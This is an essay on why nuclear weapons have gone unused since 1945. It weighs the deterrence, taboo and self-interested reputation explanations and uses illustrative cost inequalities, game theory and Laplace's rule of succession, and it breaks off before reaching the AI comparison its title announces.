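# Nuclear non-use as a self-interested tradition, and whether the same logic could restrain frontier AI

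## Why have nuclear weapons not been used in war since 1945?

No state has attacked an enemy with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed more than 100,000 people almost at once. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s. Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since 1945, and lost some, without using these weapons.

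Few people in the early decades expected nuclear weapons to go unused. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get the weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), notes that such forecasts reflected an old view that armies come to treat any new weapon as legitimate once somebody has introduced it. Poison gas was the main exception. Armies used it heavily in the First World War, but those in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second.

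Deterrence, the usual explanation, accounts for much of the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, because a state that launches one can expect one in return. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), agreed that the prospect of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other. But every other case he had discussed concerned a possible attack on an opponent without nuclear weapons, where the fear of nuclear retaliation is weak or absent.

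Nuclear powers have often fought, and sometimes lost, wars without using their nuclear weapons. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age the United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming lead, yet it fought China to a stalemate in Korea with conventional arms. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and lost. Britain sent a fleet to fight Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and used no nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) gives the sharpest example, the Gulf War of 1991, when a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in open desert, would have killed few civilians, and could have drawn no nuclear reply from Iraq.

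She also points to puzzling behavior by states without nuclear weapons. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear states, which would have been reckless had they expected a nuclear response. Most small countries do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire the bomb, then dropped the idea, though neither had an American guarantee of protection. All this is good evidence that other governments expect nuclear states to hold back, but much weaker evidence of why nuclear states do so. Scholars have offered four main explanations.

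### Four explanations

Defenders of the retaliation account reply that attacking a country without nuclear weapons could still bring a nuclear response from an ally that has them. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) includes this argument in its review of deterrence theory. The argument has some force for Korea and Vietnam, where China and the Soviet Union backed the other side, but very little for the Falklands, since Argentina had no nuclear patron. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (The Strategist, 2015) raises a different objection. If deterrence were the main reason for non-use, one would expect national leaders' memoirs to be full of relief at having been deterred, and they are not. This seems to be only modest evidence, since few politicians like to admit that an enemy frightened them.

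A second answer is that nuclear weapons had too little military utility, meaning advantage over conventional weapons against a given target, for leaders to use them. The best-known sceptic of their usefulness is the political scientist John Mueller. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) he called nuclear weapons "irrelevant" to the long peace among industrial countries, which he attributed to a distaste for major war that grew after 1918. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he doubted that commanders had often met a target that called for a nuclear weapon. Guerrillas scattered through a forest, for example, are a poor target for one. But Tannenwald objects that the decline of major war cannot explain restraint in the many small, lopsided wars that states went on fighting, and in her desert example the weapon would have worked. By about 1960, as Schelling points out, engineers could also build nuclear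 weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, so the size of the explosion was not the obstacle.

Tannenwald's answer is the nuclear taboo, the view that leaders rule out nuclear use chiefly because they feel it to be wrong or unthinkable, whatever the costs and benefits. She distinguishes the record of non-use, which is behaviour, from the taboo, which is a forceful shared belief about that behaviour, associated with danger and dread of what follows a violation. She traces the taboo to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, all of which pushed against the US government's wishes. American officials were already complaining of the "taboo" and wanting to be rid of it in the 1950s, when there was barely a tradition of non-use. She accepts that luck played a part and does not claim that the taboo explains most of the record, but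 she argues that no explanation works without it, because it changed which options leaders regarded as open to them.

The remaining explanation is that leaders fear other people's revulsion at nuclear use. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that because everyone knows nuclear attack is horrific, a state that used the weapon would damage its reputation and lose support, trade or allies. Leaders who foresee this hold back. This is called self-deterrence, since the restraint comes from their own estimate of the consequences and not from an enemy's threat of nuclear retaliation. Over time, their abstention hardens into a tradition. Other writers in the same line put more weight on the danger of setting a precedent that makes other states more likely to use nuclear weapons later. A leader could have either concern without any moral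 objection to the bomb.

### Two kinds of reasoning

Political scientists often sort these explanations using two terms from James March and Johan Olsen. Under a "logic of consequences", a person compares the likely results of the available acts and picks the best. Under a "logic of appropriateness", a person does what is proper for someone in their position in that situation, without working out the results. Explanations based on retaliation and military utility fall under the first, and the taboo falls under the second. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to find out which kind of reasoning lies behind American attitudes to nuclear use.

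The self-interested tradition fits poorly into the division between two schools of thought on nuclear non-use. In the simplest version, which Goddard described in IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, one school holds that leaders abstain because using nuclear weapons is immoral, and the other that they abstain because they fear retaliation. Neither covers a president who has no moral qualms and faces no nuclear retaliation, but who expects allies to be appalled. The fuller review by Goddard and Larkin does cover such a president's motives, but it places the fear of setting a precedent under rationalist theories and the fear of a bad reputation mostly under normative ones.

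Concern for reputation is hard to classify as either moral or self-interested. A leader who worries about looking like a warmonger is acting out of self-interest, but the reputational damage exists only because other people object morally. Paul's self-interested account therefore requires that some people have moral objections, but not that the leader does. Evidence that leaders worried about "world opinion" fits both Paul's account and Tannenwald's. To tell them apart, a historian has to find out whether the leader shared that opinion or only feared it.

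### How the idea of a tradition developed

Schelling was the first to write down the idea that a tradition of non-use restrains countries from using nuclear weapons. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he disputed the claim, then common among military planners, that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. He agreed that its physical effects gave little reason to treat it differently. He also set aside the moral question, because even someone who thought a nuclear fireball no worse than napalm had to accept worldwide revulsion as a political fact. He argued that nuclear weapons were different because there was a tradition of treating them as different. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, but everyone expects armies to use them if it suits them. For nuclear weapons there was "a jointly recognized expectation that they may not be used", which held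 despite official statements of readiness to use them and the tactical advantages of doing so.

Schelling used a small game to explain why the expectation settled on no nuclear use at all. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize only if all their answers match. People who propose a maximum yield or a list of permitted targets are unlikely to match the others, because no particular number or list stands out. Simple, all-or-nothing limits have a much better chance. The boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons is such a limit, a bright line that lets everyone see whether a state has crossed it. He concluded that the inhibition might well vanish with the first use, because it depended on what the two sides expected of each other.

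That was fifteen years after Hiroshima, when there was very little tradition to study. The historian John Lewis Gaddis had a longer record to work from. His essay "The Origins of Self-Deterrence", in *The Long Peace* (1987), covered the years 1945 to 1958, when the United States did not use nuclear weapons although it had little retaliation to fear. The term "self-deterrence" has since become attached to the self-interested account, which is slightly misleading because Gaddis gave American moral concerns a real part in the story. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote about the weight of the tradition in *Danger and Survival* (1988).

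Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, moved the argument further from morality. In a chapter for a 2004 book on ethics and weapons of mass destruction, he asked what realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, could make of norms against such weapons. According to a summary published by E-International Relations, he stressed the danger of setting a precedent and described non-use as a tradition of prudence that grew out of an understanding of how destructive the weapons are. George Quester examined what would follow if the tradition were broken in *Nuclear First Strike: Consequences of a Broken Taboo* (2006). Like Schelling in his Nobel lecture, he used the word "taboo" while arguing about practical consequences.

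Paul's 2009 book gave the idea its fullest treatment, examining the policies of eight nuclear states, from the United States and Russia to Israel and Pakistan, and what the tradition had contributed in each. A reviewer in *Contemporary Security Policy* noted that Paul used the word "reputation" in a new way. Scholars of deterrence usually mean a reputation for carrying out threats, while Paul means esteem. The two can conflict, because a government that wants enemies to believe its nuclear threats has to look willing to use the weapons, and it would lose the esteem of others if it did.

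### Tradition or taboo?

Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, saw much merit in Tannenwald's case studies but thought it far-fetched to call nuclear non-use a taboo. He argued that people who live under a taboo do not even discuss breaking it, but nuclear states have published strategies that call for nuclear use under certain circumstances, and their leaders have considered it in many crises. He made the more modest claim that a tradition of non-use deserves "partial credit", alongside other causes, for the absence of nuclear attacks on states without the weapons.

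Tannenwald had anticipated part of this criticism. In her 2005 article she conceded that the nuclear taboo is unusual because governments may own the forbidden object and prepare openly to use it, whereas a Hindu who observes the taboo on beef does not keep a supply of it. The law was also unsettled, since the World Court had declined in 1996 to say definitively that use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. She argued that a taboo is partly a matter of perception, so if leaders believe they face one, the belief affects what they do. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the word "taboo", but it partly concedes the objection to "unthinkable", because military staffs think about nuclear use in detail every year.

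Her argument about the tradition's origins is stronger. If the tradition merely served the powerful, the United States should have welcomed it, but it resisted for the first part of the nuclear age. Self-interest can explain why a president gives way to other people's horror of the bomb, but not how they came to feel it or why they feel it about small bombs as well as large ones. This does little harm to Paul's account, which concerns the leader who decides, but it means the tradition depends on opinions that self-interested leaders did not create.

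The difference between the two accounts matters most under pressure. Leaders who regard nuclear use as unthinkable do not weigh it as an option, while leaders who hold back because of the consequences could decide that a large enough benefit outweighs them. Paul expected that nuclear states could alter the tradition if material and political circumstances compelled them to, and he was uneasy that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all widened the conditions for nuclear use to cover aims such as pre-emption. Goddard and Larkin think accurate, low-yield weapons could also weaken restraint, because an attack that killed fewer civilians might seem to have fewer drawbacks. The consequences also matter less to some states than to others. As the commentator in The Strategist observed, concern for reputation restrains only those who value it, so a government that has already lost its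 good name, or that expects to be destroyed if it loses the war, has much less reason to hold back.

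## How could self-interest hold back a leader with no moral objection?

A leader who has no moral objection to nuclear weapons and faces an enemy without them may still conclude that using one would be a mistake. In *Taboo or tradition*, Paul argues that the horror of a nuclear attack would damage the attacker's reputation, that this prospect leads leaders to deter themselves, and that their self-deterrence gives rise to a tradition of non-use.

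### From horror to tradition

The horror of a nuclear attack comes partly from how suddenly it kills, since a long conventional war can kill as many people. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, compared this to road accidents. Fifty deaths in separate crashes across a large city in one day may attract little notice, but a single crash that killed 25 people would shock everyone. Radiation adds to the horror because it goes on harming people afterwards, possibly in neighboring countries that had no part in the war.

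Horror at nuclear use harms a government only if others hold the act against it. Paul gives a large part here to "reputation arbiters", meaning the scientists, strategists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries who argued over the years that nuclear use would be both disastrous and wrong. He thinks a nuclear user would project a poor image, signal bad intentions to other governments and set a bad precedent. Precedent fits awkwardly in that list because other governments would punish a nuclear user only if they disapproved of it or feared it, but they could copy it just from seeing that the weapon worked.

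Scholars have used the term self-deterrence in several ways. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, finds the first references in the late 1970s and early 1980s, some of them about the worry that NATO would refuse to use nuclear weapons on West German soil. The political scientist Robert Jervis then applied it to states frightened by "figments of their imagination". Michaels includes any restraint that comes from fear of consequences other than those the enemy has threatened, and he considers Paul's focus on reputation too narrow. For example, the CIA once estimated that Soviet forces could overcome strong Iranian resistance in 14 weeks at most, but would then need perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 troops to hold the country. That was reason enough to stay out of Iran, regardless of the Soviet Union's reputation. Nuclear use has similar drawbacks, since fallout could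 ruin the territory that the user wanted. It is easiest to subtract these practical drawbacks from the military gain and treat reputation and precedent as separate drawbacks.

Jervis's usage is a reminder that leaders hold back because of the consequences they expect, whether or not they are right. A president who badly overestimates the anger of allies will hold back just as firmly as one who judges it correctly.

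The last step, from self-deterrence to tradition, adds a second kind of motive. Paul argues that later leaders abstained partly because earlier ones had, and because they wanted the practice to continue. By then, ideas about how a responsible state behaves had mixed with calculations of self-interest, though he still ranks reputation as the primary cause. How much the tradition strengthens with age is a separate question. The calculation below would apply even to the first leader who faced the choice.

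### Who would make a nuclear user pay

Four different groups could make a nuclear user regret the decision, and they would act at different times.

| Cost | Who imposes it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Lost standing | Foreign governments and publics, and the leader's own citizens | Within days, and for as long as people remember |
| Lost allies | Governments that supply the user with bases, troops, money or diplomatic support | Within weeks or months |
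| Proliferation | Governments that decide they need nuclear weapons for protection | After some years, since a weapons program takes time |
| Precedent | Nuclear-armed states that copy the act | At an unknown date, perhaps decades later, perhaps never |

In his 1995 article, Paul supposed that leaders feared becoming "political pariahs" at home and abroad, and that anyone who casually ordered a nuclear attack would always be remembered as a dark figure. Some leaders mind that for its own sake. A coldly self-interested government cares about its standing because others withhold trade, votes or cooperation from a government that loses it. What the attack signals about the state's intentions may do it more harm. Neighbors that have watched a state use a nuclear weapon once have reason to expect it again, and they may arm themselves or move closer to the state's rivals.

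Allies can do more damage than other states to a country that uses nuclear weapons, because it depends on them. Paul thought that nuclear use in Vietnam or Afghanistan would have hurt the superpowers' efforts to win the allegiance of smaller states. Even a conventional war can bring strong pressure from an ally. According to Michaels, Israeli leaders in the Cold War expected that starting a war would damage relations with the United States and put American aid at risk, and their military planners assumed they would have only a handful of days to fight. Israel was unusually dependent, however, and a superpower has less to fear from any one ally.

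Using nuclear weapons could encourage their spread by undermining a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up the right to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have promised not to use theirs against a treaty member, unless it attacks them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear state. If one of them broke the promise, every other member would have reason to doubt its own protection. Paul argues that a reputation for non-use therefore helped Washington and Moscow to stop the spread of the weapons. He describes non-use as partly an "invented tradition", which the major powers deliberately constructed to make their nuclear monopoly look legitimate. On that view, part of the tradition began as a policy, which would explain why leaders without moral qualms made an effort to uphold it.

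A leader with no moral objection could still fear setting a precedent, even if nobody disapproved and no promise was broken. Other nuclear states would see what the weapon achieved and what followed, and revise their own plans. Ordinary people seem to grasp this argument readily. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested arguments against nuclear use on members of the public. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most of them, but the warning that others might follow the American example still reduced support for nuclear use.

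### The choice as an inequality

Put together, the four costs give a condition for when a purely self-interested leader would use a nuclear weapon against an opponent who cannot retaliate in kind. Use pays only if

G > R + A + P + D·L/(1−d)

Here G is the military gain from using the nuclear weapon instead of the best conventional alternative, minus practical drawbacks such as fallout. R is the loss of standing, A the loss of allies and P the harm from proliferation. The last term is the precedent cost, in which D is the rise in the yearly chance that the user's own country will suffer a nuclear attack and L is the loss from one such attack. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the leader weighs a loss next year compared with the same loss this year. To avoid counting one harm twice, P should cover only the lost influence and added expense of living among more nuclear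 states, and D should cover all the added risk of attack.

Using the weapon adds an expected loss of D·L every year, starting this year. The leader counts next year's loss as d·D·L, the following year's as d²·D·L, and so on. Since 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1−d), the precedent term totals D·L/(1−d).

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. Let L be 1,000, with R, A, P and the gain from use in the same units, and let D be 0.003, meaning that using a nuclear weapon raises the yearly chance of suffering a nuclear attack by 0.3 percentage points. The expected loss is then 3 a year. The precedent term is 3/0.05, or 60, for a patient leader with d = 0.95, and 3/0.2, or 15, for a leader with a shorter horizon and d = 0.8. If R, A and P add up to 35 for both, the patient leader would use the weapon only for a gain above 95, while the short-horizon leader would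 use it for any gain above 50. A battlefield advantage worth 70 would therefore be enough for the short-horizon leader but not for the patient one, though they agree about every consequence.

A leader can have a low d because of impatience, but also because they expect to lose power and so have less reason to care about what happens afterwards. If a leader discounts the future at 0.95 and has an 85 percent chance each year of staying in power, the effective discount factor is about 0.81, and the precedent term falls from 60 to about 16. This helps explain the worry that a regime losing a war is the hardest to restrain, since the person giving the order may not be around to face the consequences for the country. Even for the patient leader, about half of the 60 comes from attacks more than thirteen years away, which is longer than most presidents and prime ministers stay in office.

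The result also depends heavily on D, which is a guess. *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken* (Quester 2005) put the chance of no nuclear attack before 2045 at three in five, which implies a risk of about 1.3 percent a year of an attack anywhere in the world. An extra 0.3 percent a year for a single country is large by comparison. If the true figure were ten times smaller, the precedent term would be 6 for the patient leader and 1.5 for the other, and immediate losses would have to provide nearly all the restraint.

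The added risk could also fade over time, though the formula treats it as permanent. Quester expected that a breach would make further use more thinkable, but he noted that breaches of comparable restraints had not always led many others to follow. India and Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without setting off a wave of proliferation, and the Falklands War did not revive fighting on the high seas. If the added risk shrank by a tenth each year, the patient leader's precedent term would drop from 60 to about 21, and the other leader's from 15 to about 11.

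Quester thought that a nuclear attack could renew the world's restraint if other states united to punish the attacker and the attacker lost what it had been fighting for. General acquiescence would encourage many governments to acquire the weapons and use them. The four costs therefore do not all rise together. Harsh punishment raises R and A for the user but reduces D, because other leaders see that the attacker did not benefit. A leader who expects to escape punishment faces a small loss of standing but sets a worse precedent. That precedent will restrain the leader only if he or she is patient enough to care about its long-term effects.

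### A repeated prisoners' dilemma

The leader in the inequality takes other states' reactions as given, but those states face a similar choice. In a simple example, two nuclear powers each sometimes fight countries without nuclear weapons. Each power gains 6 a year if it uses the weapon in its own wars and loses 10 a year if the other power does so, because such attacks then become normal and may fall on its own troops, friends or cities. If both abstain, each gets 0. If both use the weapon, each gets 6 − 10 = −4. If only one does, the user gets 6 and the other gets −10.

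Two nuclear powers face a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by using the weapon whatever the other does, but if both use it, both end up worse off than if neither had. A self-interested state has no reason to hold back if the game is played once, but it can have one if the game repeats every year and each power abstains only as long as the other has. Suppose a power gains 6 in any year it uses the weapon and loses 10 in any year the other does. A power that breaks the pattern then gets 6 this year and −4 in every year after that, compared with 0 a year if both abstain. Abstaining is better whenever the gain is less than d times the loss, where d is the weight a power gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, so here d must be above 0.6. A reviewer of Paul's book in *Parameters* pointed to the same logic of national interest in no first use and no first proliferation, where each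 side holds back as long as the other does.

The real situation is less favorable to restraint in two ways. First, there are nine nuclear states, and a bad precedent harms all countries, but a state that uses nuclear weapons counts only its own share of the damage. Self-interest therefore produces less restraint than the world as a whole would want. Second, the states are unequal. The state with the strongest conventional forces gains most from a rule against nuclear weapons because it usually wins without them. A weaker nuclear state may see the bomb as its only way to offset a stronger enemy's advantage, so it has more to gain from using it and less to lose from a world where nuclear use is more common.

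In the textbook game, one side defects to punish the other. A state that copied another's nuclear attack would probably be attacking its own enemy for its own reasons rather than enforcing a rule, and it might never harm the original user. The threat from setting a precedent is therefore diffuse, which is why D could be so small.

### Why a total ban is easier to keep

A pattern of "I abstain as long as you do" works only if both sides can tell when somebody has stopped abstaining. Schelling's bright line between nuclear and conventional weapons makes this possible, but each exception blurs the line. If states accepted nuclear use against deeply buried bunkers, or as a last resort, every user would claim that its case qualified. Other states would have to judge how deep the bunker was or how desperate the government was before deciding whether anyone had broken the rule, and the user's allies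 would be inclined to accept the excuse.

Quester gives an example of how a well-intentioned exception can backfire. A state might promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, or not to be the first to use any weapon of mass destruction, including chemical or biological ones. The second promise may discourage a chemical attack, but it leaves the state free to answer one with nuclear weapons. It therefore adds a scenario for nuclear use, even though it sounds stricter.

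He was also unusually frank about what it might take to protect a simple rule. Where the facts were doubtful, as with a bomb that scattered nuclear waste or a rumored explosion of uncertain type, he suggested that governments might do best to declare that nobody had broken the taboo. He considered reshaping the taboo to allow a nuclear warhead that destroyed an incoming missile and killed almost no one. The first suggestion keeps the rule as it is by overlooking ambiguous cases, while the second changes the rule and would give other governments a model for changing it again.

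Experience with other weapons suggests that a total ban on paper is not enough. Paul finds it ironic that states have made firm legal commitments against chemical and biological weapons, yet have broken those norms more widely than the nuclear one, which has no comparable treaty behind it and which most nuclear states qualify with declared exceptions. The nuclear rule may be easier to keep mainly because everyone can see a breach, whereas Quester notes that the early symptoms of a chemical or biological attack can leave a government unsure from day to day whether one is under way. The absence of exceptions in practice preserves that advantage.

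### Does reputation depend on other people's morality?

A nuclear user loses standing only if other people object to the act, so a moral norm may be the real cause of restraint, even if it affects the leader only through self-interest. Goddard and Larkin make a version of this objection. They accept that a leader's fear of a backlash need not have an ethical basis, but they argue that the fear follows the taboo's logic of a bright line against nuclear use. Paul partly agrees, because he thinks moral and legal considerations matter to the extent that they affect reputation.

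The history of poison gas supports the objection. Michaels notes that the norm against poison was already old when the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 wrote it into law. In the First World War both sides broke it on the battlefield but rejected calls to use gas on enemy cities, because they feared retaliation and feared that appalled neutral countries would join the other side. In the Second World War Germany did not use gas on the battlefield against Poland, Norway or Greece, none of which could have replied in kind. Michaels thinks concern about international opinion and about setting off wider use is at least as plausible an explanation as gas offering no military advantage or Hitler and his generals having bad memories of it. The norm came before the fear for reputation. If people had felt about gas as they did about artillery, there would have been much less reputation to lose.

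Lost standing depends on other countries' moral disapproval, and so does part of the loss of allies. The harm to the attacker from proliferation and from setting a precedent would remain without that disapproval. A country that builds a bomb because it has seen a neighbor destroyed by one is acting out of fear, and so is an ally that stays out of a war because the fallout may reach its own territory. A general who copies a successful nuclear attack may admire it. A self-interested tradition of non-use could therefore survive without a nuclear taboo, though it would be weaker.

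Self-interest would be weakest as a restraint on leaders with short horizons, who are also the hardest to restrain. The harms that do not depend on anyone's disapproval arrive after years or decades, so these leaders hardly count them. The immediate reaction of allies and foreign publics might stop them, but that reaction depends largely on what those allies and publics think is wrong. In the illustrative example, precedent made up 60 of the 95 points of harm for the patient leader but only 15 of 50 for the impatient one.

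Goddard and Larkin object more broadly to sorting the causes of non-use into rationalist and normative schools. They argue that each school contains different mechanisms, which lead to opposite predictions. Scholars in the rationalist school conflate the damage that retaliation would do with the likelihood that it would come. Scholars in the normative school distinguish the taboo on the weapon from the rule against killing civilians, but they treat both as fixed constraints and leave out the arguments by which people reinterpret norms.

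Small, accurate nuclear weapons show why it matters what has prevented nuclear use. The B61-12, an American guided bomb, has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. Such weapons make nuclear use more likely if fear of massive damage has prevented it, but less likely if credible threats have, because an enemy will believe a threat to use them. The taboo should be unaffected because it covers every nuclear weapon, but a rule that protects civilians would do much less to prevent the use of small, accurate ones.

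Nuclear use could do less damage to a country's reputation without anybody becoming less moral. Disarmament campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and Goddard and Larkin warn that supporters of precise weapons can turn this language around and present theirs as the humane kind. If enough governments accepted the claim, a nuclear user could keep much of its standing. The harm from setting a precedent could shrink too. If attacks with small weapons became three times as likely but did a tenth of the damage, the patient leader's precedent term would fall from 60 to 18. That holds only if later users also stuck to small weapons, and the bright line exists largely because nobody can be sure they would.

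### A reputation for resolve

Concern for reputation can also push a leader towards nuclear use. A state that accepts defeat with its most powerful weapon unused may look weak. In his 1995 article, Paul conceded that the failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan had hurt the credibility of the United States and the Soviet Union as superpowers and had brought hostile regimes to power. Other states also come to expect restraint. Paul counted ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states up to 1991, and the non-nuclear side had started five of them. In 1973, Egyptian leaders confined their attack to the Sinai, which Israel had occupied, because they calculated that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to keep it. Argentina's junta considered Britain's nuclear weapons before invading the Falklands but discounted them, partly because it expected that using them would bring the world's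 anger on Britain.

Abstaining may make a state's nuclear threat less credible, which is a reason for use. This effect is probably small in most wars. Egypt and Argentina both chose aims that came nowhere near threatening their opponents' survival, so the nuclear threat may well have deterred them from attempting more. And a state can show resolve by fighting hard with conventional weapons, as Britain did against Argentina.

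A leader who has made a threat has more to lose by holding back. Sagan's "The Commitment Trap" (2000) examines the American policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which officials hint, without saying so outright, that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for such acts, and Secretary of State James Baker added that Americans would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it. Sagan argued that threats like these create a commitment as well as expressing one. If deterrence failed, a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation, at home and abroad, for keeping promises.

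A failed nuclear bluff may strengthen the tradition of non-use as well as damage the leader's credibility. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* discusses John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state who wanted to be rid of the nuclear taboo, during the crisis over Taiwan in the 1950s. Schelling thought that if the United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons and then let Taiwan fall without using them, it would have "engraved the taboo in granite".

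Researchers tested Sagan's argument in an online survey experiment with 1,001 American adults. They looked for "audience costs", the political scientist James Fearon's term for the popularity leaders lose at home when they make a threat and then back down. Each participant read posts by a fictional President Smith about an expected North Korean chemical attack. One group saw only the news that an attack was coming. A second also saw an ambiguous threat of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and a third saw an explicit threat to use the nuclear arsenal. In every version, North Korea then attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president responded with either a nuclear or a conventional strike, and participants rated how he had handled the crisis.

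When the president responded with conventional weapons, people who had read the ambiguous threat approved of him about as much as people who had read no threat, while those who had read the explicit threat approved of him significantly less. Among those who had read the ambiguous threat, he lost more support by launching a nuclear strike than by holding back. Neither threat significantly increased participants' support for using nuclear weapons. To check whether people had simply missed the hint in the ambiguous version, the researchers asked 151 others how likely various responses were. Those who had read the ambiguous threat thought nuclear use almost as likely as those who had read the explicit one did, although a sample that small could miss a modest difference.

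In the experiment, a president who backed down still ordered a conventional military strike. This fits Susan Martin's earlier criticism of Sagan's argument, that a state's reputation suffers when it fails to deliver the punishment it threatened, not when it chooses a different weapon. The result is weak evidence about a leader who has no good conventional reply. It also concerns only American voters, whereas Sagan worried about foreign governments too, and allies or enemies may judge a retreat differently. A president who wrongly believes that voters punish every bluff may still feel bound to carry out the threat.

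## Does the tradition grow stronger the longer it lasts?

In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson told a crowd in Detroit that nobody should call any nuclear weapon conventional. He said in *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (1964) that no nation had used such a weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that using one now would be "a political decision of the highest order".

The length of nuclear non-use impressed Schelling. He took Johnson to mean that the nuclear states had built up an investment in non-use since 1945, and that this investment helped make a nuclear attack a political decision and not just a military one. In a purely military choice between weapons, it would not matter how long one of them had gone unused. Schelling thought that by the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was losing in Afghanistan, everyone in authority knew that the unbroken tradition was "a treasure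 we held in common".

Johnson's next sentence gave a more ordinary reason for restraint, that nuclear use would start a series of "blows and counterblows" with an unknown outcome. He was also campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press noted in *Nuclear Arms* (1964). Two days after the speech, he told his labor secretary by phone that talk of birth defects, sterility and contaminated milk would show voters whom to fear (*LBJ & Willard Wirtz, 9 Sept. 1964*, transcribed by the historian KC Johnson). The speech is better evidence of what a candidate expected voters to accept than of how a president would decide in a war.

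Still, a long record of non-use could restrain leaders in three ways. When a government refuses to use nuclear weapons despite having something to gain, other governments learn what to expect. Armies that do not count on nuclear weapons build the conventional forces to fight without them. And a leader may dread being the one who ends the record. These restraints did not exist at the start. Schelling did not recall anyone in Washington worrying much in 1950, when American troops were in danger of defeat in Korea, about showing that nuclear weapons were usable.

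### Counting refusals

Other governments learn from a state's decision not to use nuclear weapons only if the state could have used them. In 1982 several British warships sailed for the Falklands carrying nuclear depth bombs as part of their standard armament. Britain took the bombs off the task force and fought with conventional weapons, as Inkstick recounts. Governments that were watching had reason to think nuclear use a little less likely in the next such war.

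The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a rough way to put numbers on this. If there have been n temptations, meaning occasions when a leader could gain from a nuclear attack, and u of them ended in nuclear use, the rule puts the chance of use at the next one at (u + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that every temptation carries the same unknown chance of use, and that every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely at the outset.

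As an illustration, after 5 refusals and no use, the estimated chance of use at the next temptation is 1/7, or 14 percent. If the leader facing that temptation uses the weapon, the estimate rises to 2/8, or 25 percent. After 20 refusals the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5 percent, and one use raises it to 2/23, or 8.7 percent. A single use therefore adds about 11 points after 5 refusals and about 4 after 20.

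This is the opposite of what the investment argument requires. The precedent cost in the inequality above depends on how much a nuclear attack raises the chance of later ones. If we simply count cases, that increase shrinks as the record gets longer, because one exception in 21 cases is easier to dismiss as a fluke than one in 6.

Counting does support the argument in one respect, since a breach of a long record takes longer to repair. If a breach follows 5 refusals, it takes 6 more to bring the estimate back down to 14 percent. If it follows 20, it takes 21 more to get back to 4.5 percent. At the pace of the ten wars Paul counted up to 1991, 21 refusals would take about a century. But a leader who discounts the future would give little weight to how long the repair takes.

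A breach does more harm as the tradition ages only if the record is evidence of something that a single breach can disprove. Suppose governments at first think it equally likely that a convention against nuclear use is or is not in force. If it is, nobody uses the weapon. If it is not, leaders use it at one temptation in five. Each refusal makes the convention more believable, because a clean run would be less likely without one. The estimated chance of use at the next temptation therefore falls as the record grows. A single use proves that there is no convention, and the estimate jumps to 20 percent however long the record was.

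| How governments reason | Refusals so far | Estimated chance of use at next temptation | Estimate after one breach | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 5 | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| Plain counting | 20 | 4.5% | 8.7% | 4 points |
| All-or-nothing convention | 5 | 4.9% | 20% | 15 points |
| All-or-nothing convention | 20 | 0.2% | 20% | 20 points |

Under an all-or-nothing convention, a breach does more damage the older the convention is, but most of the increase comes early. With these numbers, a breach adds 10 points before there is any record, 15 after 5 refusals and almost 20 after 20 refusals, and it can never add more than 20. The refusals of the first few decades would therefore have increased the damage from a breach far more than all those since. This result depends entirely on the assumption that one nuclear attack would end the convention.

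### Why one breach might end the convention

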